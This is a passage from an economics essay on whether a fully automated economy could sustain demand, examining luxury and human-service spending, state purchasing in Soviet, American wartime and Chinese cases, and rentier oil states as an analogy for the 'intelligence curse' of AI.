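| Household survey | 22.9% (2024) | 39% (2025) | Roughly flat |
| Survey adjusted to national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | – | Flat since 2000 |

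The economist Antoine Levy argues that the Moody's figure for the top tenth is implausible. According to Advisor Perspectives, Levy puts that group's share of income after taxes and benefits at between 30% and 37%, and its share of spending must be lower because it saves more. If it received 37% of income and saved a fifth of that, while everyone else saved nothing, it would account for 32% of spending. The share could be higher, because rich people can also spend by selling shares or borrowing against them. Around a third seems a reasonable guess.

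Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, does not insist on a specific figure for top earners' share of consumer spending, but he would "fight hard" for the claim that it has risen over three decades. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics disagrees. He puts the top fifth's share at a steady 40% in Axios' *Economists are questioning the K-shaped narrative* (2026).

In the running example, owners would have to account for 70 of the 75 units of consumption, or 93%, which is far more than even the highest of these estimates. They would probably also make up much less than a tenth of the population.

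### Citigroup's plutonomy

In *Plutonomy*, the Citigroup analysts Kapur, Macleod and Singh (2005) gave that name to economies in which a wealthy few power growth and consume much of what it produces. They argued that the United States, Britain and Canada were examples, and told investors to forget the "average consumer" and buy shares in companies that sell to the rich, such as Bulgari. Their basket of such shares had beaten the world market by 6.8% a year since 1985, though they chose it knowing which companies had done well.

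They also claimed that inequality can raise consumption, the opposite of what Sismondi and Keynes feared. When share prices boom, the rich feel wealthier and spend some of the gain, which lowers total saving if the rich receive a large part of national income. They cited research finding that the top fifth of American households saved 8% of their income in 1992 but spent 2% more than they earned in 2000.

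At those rates the missing 55 would be easy to fill, but the comparison overstates how much owners spend. The top fifth includes millions of salaried people, and household saving leaves out the profits that companies keep and reinvest. Kapur and colleagues found that the very rich owed their gains since the mid-1980s mainly to huge salaries. Full automation would presumably end many of those salaries too.

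Spending by the wealthy also depends on share prices. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reports that the real net worth of the top 1% has risen more than 25% since 2023, largely because of financial assets, compared with less than 10% for the middle 40% of households. Zandi warns that a fall in the stock market could make the rich more cautious and weaken the wider economy.

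Hoham and Yang tested this by running a model of household spending with the 1998 and 2022 distributions of income and wealth. In the more unequal economy, higher unemployment reduces consumption by less, while a year of zero returns on assets reduces it by more. Both differences are small, but they could become large if owners did nearly all the consuming, because profits would depend on owners' spending, and that spending would depend on the value of their shares.

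### Wants without a limit

Wealthy owners can always use money to bid for things nobody can make more of, such as beaches, old paintings and the best addresses. Slump models in which owners have enough of everything assume instead that owners run out of uses for money. Such bidding still adds little to demand for new production, because buying a beach, like taking over a company, only transfers something that already exists.

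Other wants do require new output. Trammell discusses several in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought. People might always want more years of life, or more research into new products. Philanthropy could absorb even more output. If machines could create happy artificial minds, someone who wanted as much happiness as possible would always want to pay for another one. Philanthropists could also give money to poor people, who would then be able to buy things again.

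In some markets, people want more than their rivals have, so the value of a purchase depends on what others buy. Trammell's examples include lawyers, cybersecurity, marketing and beauty products. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending, neither is any closer to winning, but it would be risky for one side to cut back alone. This kind of demand could grow for a long time, although Trammell notes that beyond some point more lawyers may not change the verdict.

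Space projects are harder to classify. Patel mentions Elon Musk's interest in building mass drivers, a kind of launcher, on the moon. Unlike a beach, a rocket has to be built, and it adds to aggregate demand whether its owner sees it as a business or a hobby.

Rich people can also compete for status by owning more productive capital than their neighbours. Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth is Meta stock. Patel points out that Zuckerberg could have Meta pay large dividends and spend the money himself, but he prefers that the company build data centres.

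Over time, owners who reinvest most of their returns would come to hold most of the wealth. Suppose two people each own 100 and earn 10% a year. One consumes half of each year's return and the other a tenth, so together they consume 30% of their income. After 50 years the first owns about 1,150 and the second about 7,440, and together they consume only 15% of their income, although neither has changed the share they consume. Luxury consumption is therefore an unreliable long-run replacement for mass demand. Total demand need not fall short while the second owner spends the rest on machines, but this again raises the question of how long such investment can continue.

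### Paying for the human touch

Owners might want some services because a person provides them, such as a concert, a tennis match or a doctor's reassurance. Machines cannot replace people in these services, however capable they become. Owners' spending on them would become wages, which workers would then spend.

Suppose owners in the running example spend 20 on human services, and the other 80 of output has a labour share of 5%. Workers earn 20 + 4 = 24 and spend all of it on machine-made goods. With investment at 25, owners now have to consume 51 instead of 70 to keep output at 100.

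Trammell shows that even a weak taste for human work could be enough to keep the labour share high. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have, L is the amount of human work they buy, and e is about 2.718. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. But as machine-made goods become plentiful, an extra one is worth very little and its price collapses. If L stays at 1, the formula gives these results:

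| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Human work is also a luxury in this model. People with small budgets buy none of it, while people with enormous budgets spend most of their money on it.

Trammell doubts that this will happen, partly because people's time is limited. An hour spent with a human performer can't be spent on machine-made entertainment that may be much better, and people already turn down most films they would mildly enjoy. Firms also keep inventing substitutes. Coca-Cola's original drink has a loyal following and its maker controls the supply, yet its share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as rivals brought out new drinks.

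Forethought's essay also cites Hubmer (2023), who finds that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of income fell anyway, because firms kept finding new uses for capital. Trammell concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow this fall but not reverse it. Even a stable labour share would not restore mass purchasing power if a few star entertainers received most of that income.

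Imas is more hopeful, and describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it. If there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell sharply, while bids for the AI-made one did not change. This suggests that buyers pay for a connection with one particular person, which would spread income more widely than stardom does. But the participants had grown up without good AI substitutes, and a liking for unique prints is weak evidence of how many people a billionaire would hire.

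A very small elite would also have too little time to use everyone else's personal services. If one person in 10,000 were an owner, each owner would have to employ the other 9,999 in personal service for all of them to have jobs. An owner might keep a huge entourage for show, but could not spend meaningful time with most of its members.

### Turning car factories into shipyards

Before automation, the example economy makes 60 units of goods for workers and 15 for owners. If owners then fill the whole gap in demand by consuming more, the economy has to make 5 units for workers and 70 for owners. Factories, shops and flats that used to provide 55 units for workers must switch to other uses or close.

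If each unit of yearly output takes three units of buildings and equipment, 165 units of capital are in the wrong industries. Even if firms could adapt half of that capital at no cost, replacing the rest would take more than three years of all investment, at 25 units a year. General-purpose robots would shorten the transition, since the same robot might be able to build a car or a yacht.

Converting production to serve a wealthy minority would itself create demand for new equipment. The people most at risk are the owners of supermarkets, budget airlines and car plants, and their lenders. If they cut their spending, or their banks stop lending, the conversion could start with a slump.

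Some of the loss would be permanent. Suppose a new car model costs $2 billion to develop and $20,000 per car to build. Each car then costs $22,000 if there are a million buyers, but $220,000 if there are only 10,000. Without a mass market, owners would therefore get less for their money and would lose some products altogether.

AI might reduce this problem, because much of a development budget goes to skilled work. If machines could develop the car for $20 million, it would again cost $22,000 with only 10,000 buyers. If some products stayed expensive to develop, such as drugs that need large clinical trials, owners would have a reason to want many other customers to share the cost, even if the owners' profits did not depend on those customers.

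## The state as the main buyer

A state can replace missing consumer demand by ordering roads, weapons, hospitals or research, and it can keep ordering them when private buyers spend less. How much it has to order depends partly on how it pays for them.

In the running example, automation leaves wages of 5 and profits of 95 at full output. Suppose investment stays at 25 and owners follow their usual spending rule. The state can then restore full output by taxing owners or by borrowing from them:

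| | Taxing owners | Borrowing from owners |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, all spent | 5 | 5 |
| Owners' consumption | 15 | 26 |
| Investment | 25 | 25 |
| Government purchases | 55 | 44 |
| Owners' profits after tax | 40 | 95 |

If the state taxes owners, it has to collect and spend 55, the whole amount that workers lost. Owners keep 40, which is what they earned before automation. If the state borrows instead, it doesn't need to buy as much, because owners keep all 95 and consume more. They save 44 of the 95 as government bonds.

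Borrowing looks much better for owners, but the bonds are a claim on future taxes, and almost nobody except the owners would have an income to tax. If the state borrowed 44% of output every year, its debt would level off at about nine times yearly output in an economy growing at 5% a year, or about twice yearly output at 25%.

The state could also create money to pay for its orders, leaving owners with cash or bank deposits instead of bonds. This mostly raises production while factories are idle, but mostly raises prices once they are busy. Russia's government created money to pay for the First World War, and by 1916 prices were rising by 6% a month (Harrison 2016, *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941*).

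Finally, the state can direct production itself. The profits of firms it owns already belong to it, and it can give commands to the rest. Harrison defines a command as an offer to buy that the seller cannot refuse. By 1917, government purchases had reached nearly 40% of GDP in Britain, 50% in France and 60% in Germany, so a state has bought more than 55 of every 100 units before, at least in wartime. Those governments also held down prices and decided which firms got materials and workers.

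### Feldman's planning model

In *National Income and Its Growth* (1928), G. A. Feldman, an economist at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, modeled what happens when planners decide where new machines go. The model has one sector that makes machines and another that makes consumer goods. Feldman points out that machines stay in the sector that installs them, because a weaving loom can't be used to build a rolling mill.

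Let v be the capital-output ratio, the amount of capital it takes to produce one unit of output a year. Machine makers with capital K then produce K/v of new machines a year. If planners send a share γ of these back to the machine makers, the machine makers' capital grows by γK/v a year. Dividing by K gives

growth rate of investment = γ/v

With v = 4, investment grows by 5% a year if γ is 0.2, and by 15% if γ is 0.6. The rest of the new machines go to the consumer-goods sector, so a high γ holds consumption back at first and raises it later. The table starts with consumption of 80 and investment of 20, and assumes that machines never wear out.

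| Year | Consumption, γ = 0.2 | Consumption, γ = 0.6 | Investment, γ = 0.2 | Investment, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 103 | 95 | 26 | 42 |
| 10 | 132 | 126 | 33 | 90 |
| 15 | 169 | 193 | 42 | 190 |
| 20 | 217 | 334 | 54 | 402 |

Consumption is lower under the high-investment plan for nearly 12 years, and cumulative consumption takes about 16 years to catch up with the other plan. The wait is proportional to v, so the values in Feldman's own examples, about 2 and about 1, would shorten the 12 years to about six and three.

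If γ is 1, investment grows by 25% a year and consumption stays at 80 forever. Feldman thought such "production for its own sake" made sense only as a temporary way to raise consumption later. But the model works at any γ, and planners who cared only about steel could keep γ high indefinitely.

Planning also removes the coordination problem that Kalecki saw in Tugan-Baranovsky's machine economy, because the planners order all the machines and decide who gets them.

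Weitzman (1971) argues in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital* that the model exaggerates how hard it is to move capital between sectors. A railway, for example, can carry building materials or flour, so planners could return to consumer goods faster than the table suggests. The model also assumes that the economy always has spare workers, though Weitzman notes that no one expects this to last forever. Under full automation, that assumption would more or less hold indefinitely, if robots count as capital.

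### Soviet industrialisation

Feldman's model was the theoretical basis for Stalin's policies, according to Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* The state raised investment from 8% of output in 1928 to over 20% in the mid-1930s. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, estimates that the share of producer goods reinvested in the producer-goods sector rose from 7% to 23%.

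By Harrison's figures, household consumption fell from four-fifths of national spending in 1913 to just over half in 1940, with most of the change between 1928 and 1937. Consumption's share falls by a similar amount in the table's economy when γ is 0.6, from 80% to 55% of output in 12 years, but the amount people consume rises by 84%. Harrison finds that Soviet consumption barely increased, although output per head was 50% higher in 1940 than in 1913.

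Part of the reason is that the new factories were inefficient at first. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that productivity outside farming fell by a third between 1928 and 1933. The state also spent heavily on arms, and its treatment of farmers was disastrous. It forced them into collective farms, which had to deliver the state's quota before their members could share what was left.

The Soviet state raised much of its money through a sales tax called the turnover tax, which balances the government's budget in Allen (1997), *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development*. The tax fell mainly on the rural population, because farmers had to deliver what the state demanded even when it paid them very little.

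Harrison estimates that the famine of the early 1930s killed around 6 million people. Historians' estimates range from 5 million to 10.8 million, according to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024) in *New Russian Economic History*.

Economists still disagree about how other people's living standards changed. Early Western studies found that consumption per head did not return to its 1928 level until around 1950. Allen later estimated that it rose by a quarter during the 1930s, with the gains going to people who lived in cities or moved there. Other historians think Allen overestimates how much food was available. Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude that living standards rose modestly at best between the wars.

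Allen's simulations also suggest that reinvesting more producer goods had raised consumption per head by 1940, as Feldman had predicted. Collectivisation added only about 8% to the capital stock, so on this account most of the industrial growth did not require the policy that led to the famine.

Cheremukhin and colleagues are more critical. They estimate a welfare loss, compared with a continuation of the Tsarist economy, equal to 24% of consumption in 1928–40, followed by a gain of about 16% for the generation born in 1940. More than half of that loss reflects the small capital stock the country had in 1928, which Stalin's policies did not cause. But the estimate leaves out the harm from political repression.

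Harrison describes the Soviet economy as a sellers' market, in which high and rising public investment created more demand than industry could meet. State shops had low prices and often bare shelves. When the state buys this much, consumers risk a shortage of goods.

The Soviet economy grew rapidly until about 1970. Output growth slowed to 2% a year in the early 1980s, even though the capital stock was still growing by more than 6%. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

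### The American war economy

The United States shifted its economy to state orders much faster and left most firms in private hands. In the US national accounts, government purchases rose from about a sixth of GDP in 1940 to nearly half in 1944, while household consumption fell from about 70% to a little under half. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and made tanks, engines and aircraft parts instead.

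Taxes paid for somewhat less than half of the war, and borrowing and money creation covered the rest. The number of people paying federal income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million. Households earned good wages but could not buy many of the things they wanted, and saved around a quarter of their after-tax income, partly in war bonds.

American unemployment fell from nearly 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, which is strong evidence that state orders can end a shortage of demand. But they cannot make up for lost capacity. Harrison compared the great powers and found that Soviet national income fell by 43% between 1940 and 1942, after the German invasion, while the American economy expanded.

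The change in American living standards is less clear. Official figures show that total consumption, adjusted for inflation, rose slightly. The economic historian Robert Higgs has argued that these figures are too favourable, because price controls hid inflation and people could not buy goods such as new cars at any price. Full employment was also partly due to the draft, since about 12 million people were in the armed forces by 1945.

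This arrangement ended with the war. Government purchases dropped to about a fifth of GDP in 1946, but households had jobs and savings. They spent enough on cars, homes and appliances to keep unemployment at around 4% and avoid the depression many economists had feared. Under full automation, wage earners could not replace the state's spending in this way if it stopped buying.

### China's low consumption share

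Soviet industrialisation influenced Mao's economic policy, as Cheremukhin and colleagues note, but China's economy now relies much more on markets. Household consumption in China rose from about 35% of GDP around 2010 to about 40% in 2024, compared with about 68% in the United States.

Government consumption is only about a sixth of China's GDP, so the state is not the main buyer in the narrow sense. But investment makes up about 40%, and the state strongly influences it through state-owned companies, local governments and banks. Local governments have paid for roads, railways and industrial parks by borrowing and by selling land-use rights.

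Living standards can rise rapidly even when consumption is a low share of output. If an economy grows tenfold while consumption falls from 50% to 35% of output, people consume seven times as much as before. Chinese households became much richer in this period, unlike Soviet households in the early 1930s.

Economists disagree about the size of the gap and its cause. Official statistics probably understate the value of living in one's own home, and they count free health care and schooling as government consumption. Correcting for both would raise the household share, though probably not to American levels. Some economists blame policies that hold down household income, such as low interest on bank deposits. Others put more weight on high saving by families who worry about medical bills and old age.

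China's system has come under strain since the property market began to slump in 2021. Many local governments are heavily in debt, and the average price of the country's output fell each year from 2023 to 2025. Foreign buyers have taken some of the excess output, and China's trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025. This is closer than anything in the Soviet case to the shortage of customers that underconsumption theorists feared. China's experience suggests that a state can keep investment high for decades and still have trouble finding worthwhile projects.

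### States that still needed people

In all three countries, households bought about half of output or less for several years, and production did not collapse for lack of customers. This is good evidence that mass consumer demand does not have to be the largest part of spending. But even the lowest of these shares is far above the 5% of output that wage earners would buy in the running example.

All three states also depended on huge numbers of workers and soldiers, so they had reasons other than sales to keep most people fed. Harrison writes that the Soviet security police reported on the mood in large factories and offices, and that Stalin responded to discontent by sending extra supplies. The Bolsheviks remembered that hunger had helped bring down the Tsar.

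The Soviet state also used the courts to keep people working. Zhuravskaya and colleagues count some 13 million people punished under laws introduced in 1940 and 1941 for absence from work and other breaches of labour discipline. If machines did the work, a state would have no reason to punish absence, but it would also have one less reason to send people food.

The Soviet state took so much grain from peasants that millions starved, even though it relied on them to feed its cities and army. Because the states in these cases still needed people's work, the cases cannot show how a state would treat people whose work it did not need at all, although the famine gives reason for concern.

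### What an automated state would buy

A state that owned most of the machines in a fully automated economy could order weapons, power stations and research on any scale its factories could supply, and it would pay for all of it from the machines' output. Rivalry with other states could sustain these orders for a long time.

If the state were the main buyer, it would be much harder to know whether its orders were worth making. A factory that makes bad shoes loses sales when people are spending their own money, but statisticians usually value a bridge ordered by the state at what it cost. Output in the running example is therefore 100 whether the state spends its 55 on hospitals, missiles or unused bridges.

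Some early Soviet planners wanted to eliminate all buying and selling. *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* quotes a plan to keep products in communal warehouses and deliver them "to those who need them". That leaves open who decides what people need. The state soon went back to paying wages that people could spend in shops.

Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister for industry, proposed a partial remedy in 1931. Factories would buy their own supplies on a wholesale market and cover their costs with money from satisfied customers. Harrison reports that suppliers feared losing central control, while buyers made demands that industry could not meet. Stalin and Molotov, the prime minister, also wanted to keep deciding who got what, and their opposition defeated the proposal.

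Managers were instead judged against the plan, which often discouraged improvement. According to Allen, switching to a new product temporarily reduced output, so a manager who tried it could lose the bonus for meeting the target. The organisation that made two-thirds of the country's oil-field equipment used its research facilities for current production because demand for drilling rigs was so high.

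Many specialists think such incentives caused the slowdown after 1970. Allen doubts this because the incentives had existed for decades. He blames bad investment decisions made after spare workers ran out, and the diversion of research to the military. An automated state would not run out of workers, but it could easily repeat both mistakes.

AI might make planning more efficient. In the compute and energy economy, the technology alone determines that energy is worth twice as much as compute, so planners could find the cheapest way to build a missile without observing what consumers buy. But they cannot use these calculations to decide whether another missile is worth more than a hospital.

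To learn what people want, the state could ask them through elections or surveys, or give them money and watch what they buy. Otherwise its rulers would have to buy according to their own goals. Some results are easy to check, such as whether a power station produces electricity. But weapons may get no real test until there is a war, and basic research can take decades to prove useful. Stalin's goal was military and industrial power, and Harrison thinks the command economy gave him that.

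## Economies that live on resource exports

Some states already live on income that most of their people do nothing to produce. An offshore gas field needs rigs, pipelines and a plant to liquefy the gas, but few workers once it is running. Foreign companies often supply the equipment and engineers, foreign utilities buy the gas, and the revenue goes to the companies and the government. Such an industry is an enclave, meaning it operates inside a country but buys little from local firms and sells little to local people.

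Saudi Arabia's national oil company, Aramco, employs about 75,000 people in a country with around 17 million workers. Oil and gas still make up about a quarter of Saudi output and brought in about 60% of government revenue in 2024. Saudi household consumption is a little over 40% of GDP. In Equatorial Guinea, oil and gas provide most of the country's exports and state revenue, although production has declined and the economy has shrunk in most years since 2013.

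In the early 2010s, Qatar's household consumption was less than a fifth of GDP, well below the share in wartime America or the Soviet Union. Exports came to more than two-thirds of GDP, and the country easily found foreign buyers for its gas.

Exports could also fill the gap in the running example. If foreigners bought goods worth 44 a year and sold nothing in return, the state would not need to borrow 44 from owners and spend it. Owners would instead add 44 a year to their foreign bank deposits, shares and bonds.

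Most resource exporters can also sell as much as they produce without affecting the price. *The Natural Resource Curse* (Frankel 2012) gives three conditions for this: the country has little monopoly power, trade barriers are low, and buyers do not care whose product they get. Most oil producers roughly meet these conditions, though Saudi Arabia is too large to meet the first. The price Equatorial Guinea gets for a barrel of oil therefore does not depend on how much its own people can afford.

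### Income without taxpayers

A rent is income from owning something scarce, above what it costs to produce. A rentier state lives on such income instead of taxing its population's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) credits the economist Hussein Mahdavy with the term's modern meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. These rents can come from sources other than oil. Egypt earns them from the Suez Canal, and Jordan has received them as foreign aid. The Belfer Center (2026) thinks Middle Eastern governments are good enough at finding new rents to survive a move away from fossil fuels.

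Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, adds the conditions that rents dominate the economy and come from abroad, that only a few people generate them, and that the government is their main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s closely met these conditions. Oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue, and 2 to 3% of the labour force produced 60 to 80% of GDP.

The rest of the population lived on this money as it was distributed. In the early 1950s, Kuwait's ruler began buying land from prominent families for far more than its market value. Throughout the Gulf, citizens could usually expect a government job, and foreign companies could sell their products only through local agents. When Kuwait gave each citizen the right to buy shares in new companies, people who didn't want the shares sold that right, using their citizenship certificates as proof.

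Ordinary Kuwaitis therefore had money to spend, but the oil sales that funded their spending did not depend on it. If the government had kept all the money, the country would still have exported as much oil. In Reuther's car industry, by contrast, workers' wages helped to pay for the cars.

The political scientist Giacomo Luciani, who worked with Beblawi, distinguished states funded by their own people's production from states that allocate money they receive from elsewhere. A state that needs taxes has to persuade people to pay them, and historians have traced the English and French parliaments partly to this bargaining. A state that allocates outside money does not need to bargain for taxes. Beblawi writes that Gulf citizens, who paid virtually no tax, were "far less demanding in terms of political participation".

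Ross describes other ways oil money could protect rulers. They can use it to buy support, crowd out independent businesses and associations, or pay for more soldiers and police. Some specialists on the Middle East also dispute the tax argument. Ross quotes one of them, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes there had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

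Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared that score with the country's fuel and mineral exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He allowed for the country's previous score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Countries with more oil became less democratic, or democratised more slowly. Oil dependence at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. The effect was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, new oil exports of $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 if income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people, did not have this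 effect.

The evidence for the tax mechanism is weaker. If low taxes explain why oil harms democracy, the estimated effect of oil should shrink once the comparison accounts for taxes. It shrinks by 17%. Accounting for government consumption instead reduces it by 7%, and accounting for military spending reduces it by 6%. All three changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

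A bigger problem, noted in a footnote in Ross's article, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil exporters may differ from other countries in lasting ways, such as a long history of monarchy, that would have made them less democratic even without oil.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income grew. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, they found this pattern in only eight. In 19, more resource income went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no resource curse in statistical models covering up to 163 countries.

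*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) uses the same data to argue that the curse began around 1980. Before the 1970s, a few Western companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the oil or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil harms democracy by giving rulers money, data from before that change should show little effect.

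Comparing oil states only with their own past doesn't show how democratic they would have become without oil. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it.

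This is a good reply, but the size of the effect depends heavily on when the curse is assumed to begin. About $2,600 in extra oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the curse begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, and oil prices rose sharply in the same decade.

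In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), Ross finds robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last longer, which seems a fair reading. This claim is narrower than saying that oil destroys democracies, and Andersen and Ross mention studies that find no average effect of oil on countries that are already democratic.

### Norway, Botswana and Oman

*Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness* (Wiens, 2013) explains this difference by modeling how a state and its citizens bargain. A government responds to citizens when it needs their support and they can credibly threaten to withhold it. Resource money can remove the need for their support, because the government no longer depends on their taxes. It can also weaken their threat, for example by paying for a loyal army. But if courts, elections and a free press already constrain the government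 when the money arrives, its leaders may be unable to use the money in these ways.

Norway, the standard example, had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an effective civil service, when it found oil in the late 1960s. It now saves much of its oil income in a public fund, which *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) values at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

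Botswana was much poorer, but it too had working institutions before resource money arrived. Chiefs had long discussed public decisions in open assemblies, where people could criticise them. The country held its first national election in 1965, two years before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2010) reports that diamonds later supplied 40% of GDP, and that Botswana spent heavily on education and had the fastest growth in the world after 1965.

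Nigeria, by contrast, spent much of its oil era under military dictators who plundered the revenue. That revenue rose from $33 per person in 1965 to $325 in 2000, but average income did not grow. The share of people living on less than a dollar a day rose from 26% in 1970 to almost 70% in 2000. These cases fit the argument about institutions, but three countries are too few to prove it, and they differ in many other ways.

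Living standards can improve without democracy, however. Van der Ploeg counts the United Arab Emirates as a success because it used oil money for free health care, education and infrastructure. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s and received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

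*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, is wrong to include Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference between oil states that share their income widely and those that don't to the threat of revolt. They expect rulers to keep most resource income unless they fear their people enough to share it.

### The intelligence curse

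In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this argument to AI. They write that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money, through taxes or profits, and can help remove them from power. A government that needs skilled taxpayers builds schools, and a company that needs programmers pays them well. If AI does the work instead, spending on people no longer brings a return.

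They expect states to get more of their money from taxes on AI companies, and suggest tracking the sources of public revenue to detect this shift. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. They say oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, though the recent Saudi share is lower.

Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in some respects. Oil runs out, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries. An oil state also needs human officials and soldiers, whom AI might replace. They doubt that Oman's path would still be possible, because AI surveillance and cheap drones could make a revolt hopeless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) also uses rentier states as a warning of what happens to civic participation when a state doesn't need its citizens' taxes.

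The research on oil supports part of this. It gives good reason to worry about countries that are autocratic when AI income arrives, but much less reason to expect established democracies to collapse. Drago and Laine acknowledge that democratic countries have avoided the resource curse, and consider democracy probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. But no oil-rich democracy has spent decades with hardly any of its people working. Most Norwegians have jobs and pay taxes, so we can't tell from Norway whether its institutions would last if they didn't.

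It is also unclear how taxes on AI companies would affect accountability. In Ross's test, taxes on profits are among those associated with more democracy, so a state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would not look like a rentier state by that measure. But if taxes matter because millions of people pay them and object to misuse, taxes from five companies would do little for democracy and might mainly make the government responsive to those companies.

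Competition is a more basic reason to doubt the comparison between AI and oil. An oilfield keeps most of its value while the owner does nothing. Frankel explains that the owner can even profit by leaving oil in the ground, if its price is likely to rise faster than money in the bank would grow. An AI model loses value whenever a rival releases a better or cheaper one, so its owner has to keep spending on research and computers to stay in business and cannot simply live on the income.

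Competition also reduces the rent itself. Suppose an AI service costs 30 to provide and saves a customer 100 in wages. A company with no rivals can charge almost 100 and keep nearly 70. If several companies offer the service, the price falls towards 30, and most of the gain goes to the firms that use it or, if those firms also compete with each other, to their customers. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect rents from the whole economy, but that would require lasting protection from rivals. Otherwise, the rents might go to owners of things that competitors cannot easily copy, such as land, mineral deposits or sites with cheap power.

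This objection is strong against the idea that AI companies will resemble oil states, but the competition it describes would do little to help people without jobs. Lower prices are useless to somebody with no income. A company that has to reinvest everything to keep up with its rivals may also have less to spare for the public than a monopolist would. The incentive that worries Drago and Laine arises when people's work is no longer needed, which can happen whether or not AI companies compete.

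### No customers outside the world

The analogy with oil is much weaker for demand. Qatar's industry could do without Qatari consumers because it sold abroad. Japanese and British households used its gas for heating and electricity, or bought goods from factories that ran on it, and they paid mostly out of wages. Demand for Qatar's gas was derived demand that ultimately depended on mass consumers in other countries.

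When those consumers cut back, oil exporters suffer quickly. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic kept people at home, oil prices collapsed, and one American benchmark briefly fell below zero. Frankel notes that supply and demand for commodities respond little to prices in the short run, so a loss of customers causes a very large drop in price. In normal times, a single small exporter can ignore this because its sales barely affect the world market, but exporters as a group cannot.

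Suppose the world consists of two countries, A and B, and each can produce output worth 100. If A automates first, its people and firms spend only 56 at full output, so B must buy the other 44. B then has to spend 44 more than it earns, so it must borrow from A's owners or sell them its assets. If B later automates in the same way, it also has 44 to sell, and neither country can be the other's outside buyer.

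| | A spends | B spends | World spending | World capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A automates and B borrows | 56 | 144 | 200 | 200 |
| Both automate, at full output | 56 | 56 | 112 | 200 |

In the second row, firms could not sell 88 of their output. If nobody else bought it, each country's output would fall to about 42, as in the original example without trade.

Even the first arrangement would be hard to maintain. After ten years, B would owe A's owners 440, or more than four years of its output, before interest. Something like this happened after oil prices rose in 1973–74, when Gulf states earned more than they could quickly spend. They put much of the money into Western banks, which lent large amounts to developing countries. Many of those countries could not repay when interest rates rose in the early 1980s.

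Balanced trade does not solve the problem either. If A sells B machines worth 44 and spends the money on B's cars, somebody in A has to want those cars. Trade gives A's owners more products to choose from, and they may consume more as a result, but total spending rises only if they do, and the same was true of Hobson's foreign markets.

Norway's fund depends on the rest of the world in a similar way. It holds foreign shares and bonds, so its income comes from firms and taxpayers in other countries. One country can save for its future by collecting claims on foreigners, but the world as a whole can save only by building things, which requires someone to expect a use for them.

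Beblawi's definition addresses this difficulty by requiring that the rent come from abroad. Rent from inside the country, he argues, is only a transfer between residents and "cannot be sustained without the existence of a vigorous domestic productive sector". A country that sold AI services to the rest of the world could be a rentier state in his sense, but a fully automated world could not. Machines might provide the productive sector he thought necessary, but all the buyers would have to come from within the same economy.

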